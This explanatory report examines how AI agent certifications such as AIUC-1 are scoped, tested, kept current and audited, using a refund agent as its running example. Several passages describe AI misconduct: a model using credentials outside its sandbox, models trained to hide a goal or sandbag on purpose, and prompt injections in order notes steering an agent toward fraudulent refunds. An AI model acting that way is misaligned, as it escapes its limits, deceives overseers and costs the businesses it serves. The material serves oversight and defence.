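Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The vendor has similar freedom over which tools, data flows and deployment context are in scope. A vendor that sells both a chatbot for questions about opening hours and a refund agent could certify only the chatbot and advertise itself as AIUC-1 certified. It could also certify only the part of the refund agent that talks to customers and treat the payment tool as the customer's responsibility, which might take the agent out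 of the tool-call tests.

Under AIUC's 2026 scoping guidance, an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context now determine which requirements apply. This makes it harder for a vendor that submits a refund agent for audit to avoid the tool-call tests.

In July 2026 AIUC also proposed definitions for the Financial Stability Board's glossary. It defined an "AI agent" as software that pursues an externally set goal and can, with some autonomy, choose, order and carry out actions. It defined an "agentic system" as everything through which one or more agents operate, including tools, permissions, human oversight and the deployment environment. Under this broader definition, a vendor could hardly leave the payment tool out of an audit. But AIUC proposed these terms for the Board's report, and the AIUC-1 requirements attached to the same submission do not define them.

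The vendor still chooses which agent to submit. Schellman advises starting with the riskiest, but the published requirements do not oblige the vendor to do so. A vendor worried about failing has a reason to start with its safest agent, and buyers cannot see which agents it held back. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He warns that if the scope is as vague as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer's organisation uses.

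### Tested behaviour and enforced limits

Even within the stated scope, some of an auditor's findings are more reliable than others. A finding about the model's behaviour, such as six wrong refunds in 1,000 conversations, has a margin of error and holds only under conditions like those of the test. A finding about the payment software's check depends less on those conditions, because the software makes the same check on every request, whether the model was right, was tricked or was responding to signs of a test.

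Suppose the retailer keeps its $200 limit on each refund and cuts its daily allowance from 400 refunds to 50. Direct losses from refunds then cannot exceed 50 × $200 = $10,000 a day, if the software enforces both limits correctly. An auditor has to look for ways the limits could fail:

- The software counts refunds separately for each running copy of the agent. Ten copies could then pay out $100,000 a day.
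- Two requests arrive together when the count stands at 49. Both pass the check, and the agent pays 51 refunds.
- The count resets at midnight. The agent could pay 50 refunds just before midnight and 50 just after, which is $20,000 within minutes. A rolling 24-hour count prevents this.
- The agent has credentials that let it raise the limit or contact the payment provider directly.

The credentials matter especially because Mythos 5.1 sometimes used files or credentials from outside its sandbox in Anthropic's tests. A limit holds regardless of the model's behaviour only if the model cannot change it.

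The July text of AIUC-1 sets no amounts for the caps in D003. A company that capped refunds at $1 million a day could apparently conform, so a buyer needs to know how high the caps are.

The cap sets the maximum loss, but the test result is a better forecast for an ordinary month. At six wrong refunds per 1,000 conversations and $60 each, the retailer would lose about $18,000 a month, while the cap allows up to $300,000 in 30 days. If a phrase that reliably produces refunds starts to circulate, the test result becomes useless as a forecast, but the cap still limits the loss.

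The retailer can also enforce some rules in software instead of relying on findings about the model's behaviour. If the payment software refused refunds more than 30 days after the order date, the 30-day rule would no longer depend on the prompt, and the auditor could check it in the code. Decisions that need judgement, such as whether a shirt arrived damaged, have to stay with the model or go to an employee.

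### What the refund cap leaves open

The $10,000 cap applies only to money that leaves through the refund tool. If the agent can also issue gift cards, send replacement goods or change delivery addresses, it can cause losses that the cap doesn't limit. For example, a fraudster who can't get a $900 refund for a television might get the agent to send a second one.

Other harms involve no payment, so a dollar limit does not prevent them. The agent might misstate the returns policy, reveal someone else's address, give dangerous advice about a product or insult a customer. AIUC suggests that financial firms track the number and sensitivity of the records an agent can access, and the outside parties it can reach. The retailer could use the same information to find harms it has not yet capped.

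The cap can also cause harm. On a busy day, the fifty-first customer with a valid claim has to wait for an employee. Fraudsters who use up the allowance in the morning would block refunds for everyone else until the next day. The cap doesn't help if the agent wrongly refuses valid refunds, and the retailer may not notice these refusals because it isn't losing money on them.

### Separating instructions from data

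A cap limits the damage from an attack but doesn't stop the agent from being tricked. An ordinary agent reads its instructions together with untrusted text, such as a note attached to an order, so a prompt injection in the note can influence which action it takes next. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that blocks that influence.

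CaMeL uses two models and a layer of ordinary software. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "find the order, read the reason for the return, refund the order". The other model extracts data from the untrusted text, such as the reason for the return, but has no tools. The software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any tool call that breaks a written policy, such as a rule against sending money to an account number taken from an order note. The note may still contain false information, but it can't add a step to the program.

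CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt-injection attacks. An undefended system completed 84%. The protection depends on someone writing good policies, and it doesn't prevent a malicious note from distorting a summary that a person then reads.

CaMeL also assumes that the user is trustworthy, which suits an employee's assistant better than a refund agent. The retailer would have to write the sequence of steps itself and treat the customer's message, as well as the order notes, as untrusted. An auditor could then verify that no message can trigger a step outside the sequence, but would still need tests to learn how often the agent misjudges a claim.

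### What machine-checked proofs cover

An auditor testing the refund cap can try only some of the possible sequences of requests, but a proof can cover all of them. In formal verification, someone states a property of a program in mathematical form and writes a proof that it always holds, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that AI models suit this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof. The auditor therefore doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

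Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The one for seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives an example from a library for RISC-V processors. Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

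That proof covers every input within the size limit, which testing could not do. It does not cover longer inputs, programs that do several things at once, or other programs that use the library. It also does not show that the test programs give correct answers, since a program can return the wrong result without crashing. All 123 proofs concern ordinary software, so an auditor can't use them to predict what a language model will write.

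A valid proof can also establish less than its readers think. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the cryptography company used Claude to verify the mathematics behind its VEIL system. A mistake in the trusted base, the part the checker takes as given, had weakened one theorem. Claude proved the stronger version that the company's paper claimed, even though the weaker one would have been easier. The team found most of the project's problems only after building a tool to help people review it.

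A proof for the refund tool could show that, for every possible sequence of requests, the software never pays more than $200 at a time or more than 50 refunds in any 24 hours. This would rule out the midnight loophole. It would rule out the problem of simultaneous requests only if the mathematical description of the software allowed requests to overlap. An auditor would have to check that description and confirm that the live system runs the code the proof covers. The proof would not show that any of the 50 refunds was deserved.

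### Narrow and broad scopes

A narrow scope is meant to make an audit more informative about fewer uses. Suppose the agent does ten jobs, including refunds, delivery changes and product advice, and the auditor can run 5,000 independent conversations. If all of them are about refunds and none fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06% on the failure rate for refunds, but the audit gives no information about the other nine jobs. If the auditor instead runs 500 conversations for each job and none fails, the upper limit for each job is 0.6%, ten times higher.

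The broad audit is better for estimating the agent's overall failure rate, though. If customers use the agent equally often for each of the ten jobs, the same 5,000 clean conversations put that rate below 0.06%. An insurer that covers every failure of the agent would probably prefer the broad audit. A manager who only has to decide whether the agent may pay refunds would learn more from the narrow one.

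The narrow audit's coverage depends on whether software enforces the scope or a document only states it. If the retailer removes the tools for the other nine jobs, the agent can no longer do them, and the audit covers every action it can take. The model can still discuss anything a customer brings up, such as politics or health, so the outside tests for out-of-scope outputs (C011) remain useful.

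If the certificate names only refunds and the tools stay connected, customers will keep asking for the other jobs. Suppose 30% of the agent's 50,000 monthly conversations concern those jobs. The audit then gives no basis for estimating a failure rate in 15,000 conversations a month. AIUC-1 lists tracking of out-of-scope violations among the core controls of C004, so a buyer can ask a certified vendor how many it has detected.

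## Does an audit still hold after the system changes?

An audit report describes one configuration of the retailer's agent over a few weeks of testing. In the following months, the retailer may rewrite the prompt, the model supplier may release a new version, and the payment provider may change how it handles refunds. To keep the report relevant, the retailer can promise a version freeze, keeping the audited model, prompts, tools and settings unchanged for as long as anyone relies on the audit.

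### What a freeze holds still

Under a freeze, customers deal with the same agent the auditor tested. Later tests are also easier to interpret, because if the number of failures changes between quarterly rounds, the retailer can rule out its own edits as the cause.

Even if an agent is frozen, its failure rate can rise because customers start making different requests or fraudsters find a phrase that works. Connected services can change too. For example, a payment provider might start answering refund requests with "pending" instead of "approved", and the agent might treat the unfamiliar reply as an error and send the refund again. The auditor could not have seen this failure because every conversation in the audit used the old reply.

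The model may also be outside the retailer's control. The retailer's software sends each request to the supplier through an API, an interface between programs, naming the model it wants. A freeze means always sending the same name, but the supplier decides what runs under that name. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), a supplier might change the model to block a new kind of attack, move to different hardware, or save money by running a compressed copy. Changes can also be unauthorised or accidental. Three times in 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

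### Changes behind an unchanged name

The best-known early evidence that models change is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5 got better at the same task. Ordinary variation between runs was much smaller. When the researchers repeated the questions on the same version, 2.8% and 7.0% of the answers differed in their two checks, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The study is good evidence that behaviour can shift a lot between versions, but because OpenAI presented the March and June models as separate versions, it doesn't establish that a supplier changed one version without notice.

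*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of ChatGPT-5 run under the same API name. The tests scored harmful behaviour, such as flattering the user, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In mid-August 2025, shortly after the model's launch, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. In early October the ratio was roughly reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, so a difference in method might explain part of the gap, although the teams got similar results for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI can also point that API name at an updated version of the model, so the two tests may have run on different versions.

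An alias such as "gpt-5" is a model name that stands for whichever version the supplier currently recommends, while a snapshot name such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is meant to stand for one fixed version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model suppliers. All nine use dated or numbered names, but only five document a name that customers can use to keep using one fixed version, and only two publish a central list of what each alias currently stands for. The alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten successive releases in 19 months.

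A retailer that pins a snapshot still has to take the supplier's word for which model it is getting. Abraham and Bucknall found no supplier that lets outsiders verify that the model answering their requests is the one in its published safety tests. Anthropic came closest, because its recent reports name the exact snapshot tested. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but outsiders cannot tell which dated snapshots those were. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence. The study covers only public information, so suppliers may keep better records internally. Verification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each model by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so an auditor who records the hash can later confirm that the model is identical.

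Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company, for more than four months to measure how often models change in practice. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely first words. These probabilities shift when someone alters the model or the software that runs it, and in laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of extra training. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year on average. If changes were spread evenly, about 19% of endpoints would change between two quarterly tests and 58% during a one-year certificate.

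All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and which many companies host. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no detected changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, that is still consistent with up to 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, but it suggests that a freeze holds better with some suppliers than with others.

None of the suppliers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted confirmed a specific change. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot tell a harmless hardware change from a retrained model. It also requires the supplier to return probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that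 needs only ordinary answers. It searches for prompts on which a tiny change in the model greatly alters the answers, then keeps sending them. The researchers demonstrated it on 131 endpoints from 34 suppliers.

### What freezing costs

Freezing an agent also preserves its weaknesses. Suppose a phrase is circulating that gets the retailer's agent to approve 300 fraudulent refunds a month at $60 each, and the supplier's next model version resists it. A full re-audit might take six weeks, the middle of Schellman's range for a first AIUC-1 certification. If the retailer waits for it before switching, the delay costs about $27,000. The retailer could exempt urgent repairs from the freeze, but customers would then be using a configuration that no outsider has tested.

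Suppliers also limit how long a freeze can last by retiring old versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's model-hosting service, AWS Bedrock, kept it available for another 143 days. Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 in September 2025, about 18 months after the date in its name, and Bedrock kept it available for about 11 more months. A retailer could extend the freeze by moving its agent to Bedrock, but the same model may behave differently on another host. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. The numerical precision at which a host runs a model can also affect its answers, and Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosting companies discloses the precision it uses for each model.

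How much a company loses by forgoing improvements depends on its agent's job. Trout and colleagues say the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles every four months. At that rate, the latest agents at the end of a 12-month certificate would handle tasks eight times as long as the latest agents could at the start. Refund requests are short, so the retailer would lose little by this measure. A company whose agent writes software would lose much more and would probably give up its freeze sooner.

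Some developers have recently released new versions much more often than annual certificates are renewed. Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had reached Mythos 5.2 by November, when a certificate issued in April would still have had five months to run. DeepSeek made ten releases in 19 months, or about one every two months. If the retailer updates its model at times unrelated to AIUC-1's quarterly outside tests, each new version will run for an average of a month and a half before outsiders test it. The agent handles about 75,000 conversations in that time, and the main protection is the retailer's own testing before launch.

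### Which changes count

A full re-audit after every edit would be impractical, so someone has to decide which changes matter. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC defines a material change as one "reasonably capable of altering" a system's risk, the effectiveness of a control, the approved operating envelope or an earlier audit conclusion. Its examples include:

- a new model, model version or supplier
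- new prompts, policies, guardrails or data sources
- new tools, permissions, transaction limits or approval thresholds
- changes to the agent's memory or autonomy
- changes to monitoring, logging or hosting
- a new country, customer population or scale of use
- a near miss, worsening performance or a change in the threats the system faces.

The last item, and some of the changes in the item before it, can happen without the retailer editing the agent. Under this definition, a refund phrase spreading online is a material change even if the agent itself is frozen.

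AIUC-1 has a shorter list. E004 requires formal approval for changes that include the choice of model, material changes to the main prompt, adding or removing guardrails, and changes to the user's workflow. It also covers other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% swing in evaluation scores. It does not name new tools or new countries.

A 10% swing is a poor threshold for an agent that rarely fails. Suppose the refund agent handles 99.4% of test conversations correctly and a new prompt lowers this to 98%. The score falls by only 1.4 percentage points, but wrong refunds rise from 300 to 1,000 a month. A limit on the failure rate, such as "no more than 1%", would catch the change.

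When a change needs approval, E004 requires a named person to sign it off, and C002 requires the company to test it. E008 requires the company to review its decisions on such changes every quarter. None of the three requires the company to tell its auditor about the change.

AIUC argues that targeted reassessment is usually better than a full one. The company deploying the agent identifies which risks, controls, tests and approvals the change affects and reassesses only those, if it can show that the rest are unaffected. If the change takes the agent outside its operating envelope, the company should reconsider the whole deployment decision before expanding use. AIUC sells assessments, so recommending smaller ones seems to go against its interest, though cheaper reassessments could also make certification easier to sell.

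It is feasible to show what a change leaves unaffected in ordinary software, but much harder to do so for a model's behaviour. If the payment tool's code and settings are the same as before, so is the $200 limit. With models, Chauvin and colleagues cite research by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model in one area, meaning training it further on selected examples, also changed its answers in others. A prompt edit can have wider effects too. An instruction to be generous with returned Christmas gifts may make the agent generous with every return. After a change to the model or prompt, the auditor therefore has to test requests that seem unrelated to it.

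*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) recommends that companies keep a separate set of tests for each category of risk and block any model update that fails a set standard. In exploratory trials on several model versions, tests aimed at particular risks caught declines that overall scores missed. For the refund agent, an average over ten kinds of request could hide a jump in wrongly refunded gifts.

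Abraham and Bucknall propose that model suppliers' obligations should depend on what a change does. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, and a measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation. Suppliers would also have to disclose edits to components such as system prompts and filters, even if no one had measured an effect. Their numerical thresholds are illustrative, and they acknowledge that a supplier could optimise for the reference tests while its model drifts in ways the tests don't cover.

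### Four changes to the refund agent

Suppose the audit confirmed the $10,000 daily cap on refunds and found six wrong refunds in 1,000 ordinary conversations, all with customers writing in English. The retailer then makes one of the following changes.

| Change | Findings that survive | Findings that need retesting | Findings that lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Refund limits in the payment software; database permissions | Resistance to attack; use of tools | Failure rate of six in 1,000; the developer's test results for the old model |
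| New tool for issuing gift cards | Refund limits, if the new tool cannot alter them | Ordinary refund requests, which the agent can now settle in another way; resistance to attack | $10,000 as the most the agent can pay out in a day |
| New prompt allowing 60 days for Christmas gifts | Refund limits; the developer's tests of the model | A sample of all other requests; false statements about the returns policy | Failure rate for gift returns |
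| New country, Sweden | Results for existing customers, if nothing else changes | How the limits handle kronor; attacks and false statements in Swedish | The claim that the tests cover all the agent's customers; the review of applicable laws |

The new model weakens the audit most, because every finding about behaviour came from the old one. A forecaster could still use the old failure rate as a first guess. This method worked well on average for new GPT-5 models, but it does badly when behaviour changes sharply, which is when the retailer most needs a warning.

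The new prompt changes which answers are correct. If a customer asks to return a Christmas gift on day 40, the agent used to fail by paying the refund and now fails by refusing it. The auditor has to rewrite the scoring rules before rerunning the old conversations. If the payment software also enforces the 30-day rule, someone has to update it, or it will block refunds that the agent has promised.

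In Sweden, the auditor would find a problem in code that had passed the first audit. If the payment software compares the amount with the number 200 and ignores the currency, it will refuse any refund above 200 kronor, roughly $20. The limit works as written, but most Swedish customers seeking refunds would have to wait for an employee.

If the retailer made all four changes at once and wrong refunds doubled, the auditor would struggle to tell which change was responsible. Making them one at a time takes longer but makes the cause easier to identify. Running the old and new versions on the same conversations while the supplier still offers both also helps.

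### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues would also apply their idea of findings that lapse to certificates. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the system, with criteria for a material change. If a condition no longer held, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. For the refund agent, the conditions could include a specific model snapshot, a specific prompt version and a 15% ceiling on unusual requests.

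This works only if someone checks the conditions, and Brundage and colleagues would have faster-changing parts checked more often. Slow-changing areas such as a company's governance might need a deep review once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger their own reviews. For the fastest-changing parts, such as settings and the model's responses through the API, Brundage and colleagues call for continuous automated monitoring.

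Some of this monitoring is cheap. The retailer's software can compare the live prompt, tool list and settings with the audited copies every day and report any difference. The hourly probability check that Chauvin and colleagues developed costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at the prices they used, while an earlier method that compares whole answers costs $146. An alarm means only that the model's output has shifted, so the retailer would then have to run behavioural tests to find out whether the shift matters.

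Checking the failure rate takes more labour. Suppose employees review 500 randomly chosen conversations a week against the refund policy. At a rate of six in 1,000, they would find an average of three wrong refunds a week. If the retailer raises an alarm at seven or more, it will have a false alarm about once every 30 weeks. If the true rate triples, the alarm will go off in about 79% of weeks, so the retailer would usually know within a week or two. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the rate rises by half, the alarm will go off in only about 17% of weeks.

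False alarms become more frequent as the number of conditions grows. With ten independent checks, each as prone to false alarms as this one, at least one would go off in more than a quarter of weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting, and a certificate suspended every month because of false alarms would soon lose its value to buyers. Auditors could respond to a single alarm with extra tests and downgrade the certificate only if those tests confirm a problem.

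Organisations with information security certificates must keep their controls running and correct weaknesses as conditions change. Aviation companies must apply to amend their approvals when a change means they no longer meet the requirements. Brundage and colleagues concede that this is harder for AI, because companies update their systems more often and the effects may be subtle or gradual. Financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, but no one has yet agreed how large a change in an AI system should trigger recertification.

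Buyers would also need to hear about a downgrade. AIUC suggests that banks record a status for each AI system, such as approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. If certifiers published similar statuses, a retailer that bought its agent from a certified vendor could see that a review was pending, which a badge on the vendor's website doesn't show.

### Approving changes in advance

US law already provides for AI-enabled medical devices that change after approval. A company applying to sell one can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan that could significantly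 affect safety or effectiveness generally need a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI-enabled device software in December 2024.

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count.

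In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) discusses a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. The retailer's staff start using it to judge existing employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and add an analysis of video recordings. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared.

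Other changes to the same system are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain it on the past year's applications, lower the cut-off for the shortlist or use it for more kinds of job. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer version that significantly changes the system's accuracy. How that update is classified depends largely on whether the initial assessment allowed for it, so providers have a reason to define that assessment broadly.

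Both legal models rely on a plan written before the change, but they differ in who reviews it. The FDA examines the plan before authorising the device. Under the AI Act, the provider does its own conformity assessment for most listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, so an outsider may not see the planned changes until something goes wrong.

The EU rules for these systems also haven't taken effect yet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a deal in May 2026 moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification. Ordinary refund decisions are not on the list, so neither legal model would cover the retailer's agent.

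Assessing each system separately can also miss the effect of an approved change. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the other two systems may be receiving inputs outside the range their vendors validated, even though neither has changed.

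General-purpose assistants usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare later changes against. If a supplier gives a chat assistant the ability to plan and use tools, the assistant may begin to do things the Act treats as high-risk, even though nobody chose to use it for that purpose. Schnurr considers the current rules poorly suited to this case.

The retailer and its auditor could still agree by contract on a change plan. The plan might allow a move to the supplier's next model if that model pays no more than 40 wrong refunds in 5,000 fresh conversations. A model with the old version's rate of six wrong refunds per 1,000 conversations would pass about 97% of the time, and one with twice that rate would pass less than 1% of the time. The plan would also need separate tests for attacks and for rare, expensive failures, which a count of ordinary refunds would miss. The retailer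 would have to pin a model snapshot, because an alias could switch customers to the new model before the tests began.

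## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the company be relied on?

The retailer's change plan, with its ceiling of 40 wrong refunds in 5,000 conversations, depends on an honest count. If the true number is 45, the auditor has to find and report at least 41 of them to show that the total is over the ceiling, even though the retailer chose the auditor, pays the fee and would like to use the newer model. The auditor needs skill and access to records, such as the order dates in the database, to find the wrong refunds, and independence to report them.

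An auditor must be both able to find flaws and willing to report them. The chance that an audit exposes a flaw is the chance that the auditor finds it multiplied by the chance that the auditor then reports it.

| Auditor | Finds a flaw | Reports a flaw it has found | Chance that an agent with a clean report is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, but can only chat with the agent | 30% | 95% | 15% |
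| Full access, but the client can block the report | 90% | 40% | 14% |
| Full access and independent | 90% | 95% | 3.5% |

The chance would be 20% without any audit, so a clean report from an auditor who lacks either access or independence does little to reassure a buyer.

### What access lets an auditor conclude

Brundage and colleagues grade audits of frontier developers at four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time, and the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The audit can support a conclusion about how that system behaved, provided the company described the system truthfully. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public material, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. An AAL-3 auditor assumes even less and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks.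 Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, where verification is continuous.

Suppose a developer runs a safety test three times and gives the auditor only the best result. An AAL-1 auditor might well accept it. An AAL-2 auditor would have a fair chance of finding the other two runs in internal records or hearing about them from staff. If the company had deleted the records and coached the staff, probably only an AAL-4 audit would uncover them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now, so every current audit assumes some honesty from the developer.

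*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested how much having more access helps auditors find something a model conceals. The researchers gave a model the secret goal of exploiting errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 such errors, including giving higher scores to recipes that add chocolate where it doesn't belong. The model learned to exploit errors it had only read about, and not to admit its goal.

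Four teams that knew nothing about the goal then had three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its training data, and all three found the goal. They studied the model's internal activity, searched the training data and sent messages designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only send messages and read the replies, and did not find it.

With only one team in the restricted group, the difference could partly reflect skill. The goal was also easier to find than a real one might be, because the researchers had left documents about it in the training data. Later work supports this caution. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator used different sets of tools to audit 56 models with planted behaviours that the models do not confess to. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models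 trained on examples of the behaviour. The investigator did best with tools that only send messages to the model, although tools for examining its internals sometimes helped. Access to a model's internals is therefore useful only to an auditor who can interpret them.

Automated auditors found the goal in the original experiment much less reliably than the human teams did. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single AI investigator succeeded in about 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025), one group trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them. The second group could not identify them reliably, even with access to the models' internals.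 It had more success recovering the hidden ability by training the models further, but an auditor who can only send messages cannot train them.

The retailer can give its auditor the payment software's code, the logs and the prompt, which is enough to find ordinary refund errors. It cannot provide the foundation model's weights or training data, because the supplier keeps them. If the model has a hidden trigger, the auditor is in the same position as the fourth team in Anthropic's auditing experiment, which also lacked the weights and training data and did not find the model's hidden objective.

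AI companies have a legitimate reason to restrict access, since every auditor who sees the weights is one more person who could leak them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider having a company's own auditors, who report to its board, do the audits. In-house auditors expose fewer secrets than an outside firm, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Options for protecting secrets include tiered access, time limits and "clean rooms", which are controlled environments for examining sensitive material.

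### A review with its evidence removed

METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of what it saw, which included scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

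METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The terms of the work let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the full report of about 100 pages, and let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), keeps the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

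Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but readers still have to depend on METR's judgement. The public version estimates that benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders cannot recalculate this estimate because it includes scores for models that Anthropic has not released. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

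METR's access revealed something that readers of Anthropic's own publications could not have known. Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

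METR also has a record of publishing criticism. In May 2026 it wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it used too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. METR has little financial reason to be lenient. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. But it does depend on AI companies for access and free use of their models, which it says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided for its evaluations, research and engineering. A company that disliked its findings could stop inviting it. Anthropic did not do so. In October 2026, five months after the critical review, it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal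 tools much like that of its own risk assessors.

That arrangement sets stricter limits on what Anthropic can remove. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without approval, and that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. McCandlish described the November assessment, which had broader redaction rights, as separate from this scheme.

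METR is the only organisation with the highest of Anthropic's three grades of access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that evaluators in the lowest grade, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. If a company approves favourable reviews more readily than critical ones, the published reviews will be more favourable than the full set, even if each is honest. Readers therefore need to know which publication terms applied. Anthropic compares its scheme with banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank cannot send away, METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

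### AIUC's conflicts of interest

The retailer is more likely to deal with AIUC than with METR. AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step, as Lenny Zeltser reports in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. For example, if AIUC raised its pass mark, fewer vendors would qualify, and it would earn less from certification and insurance.

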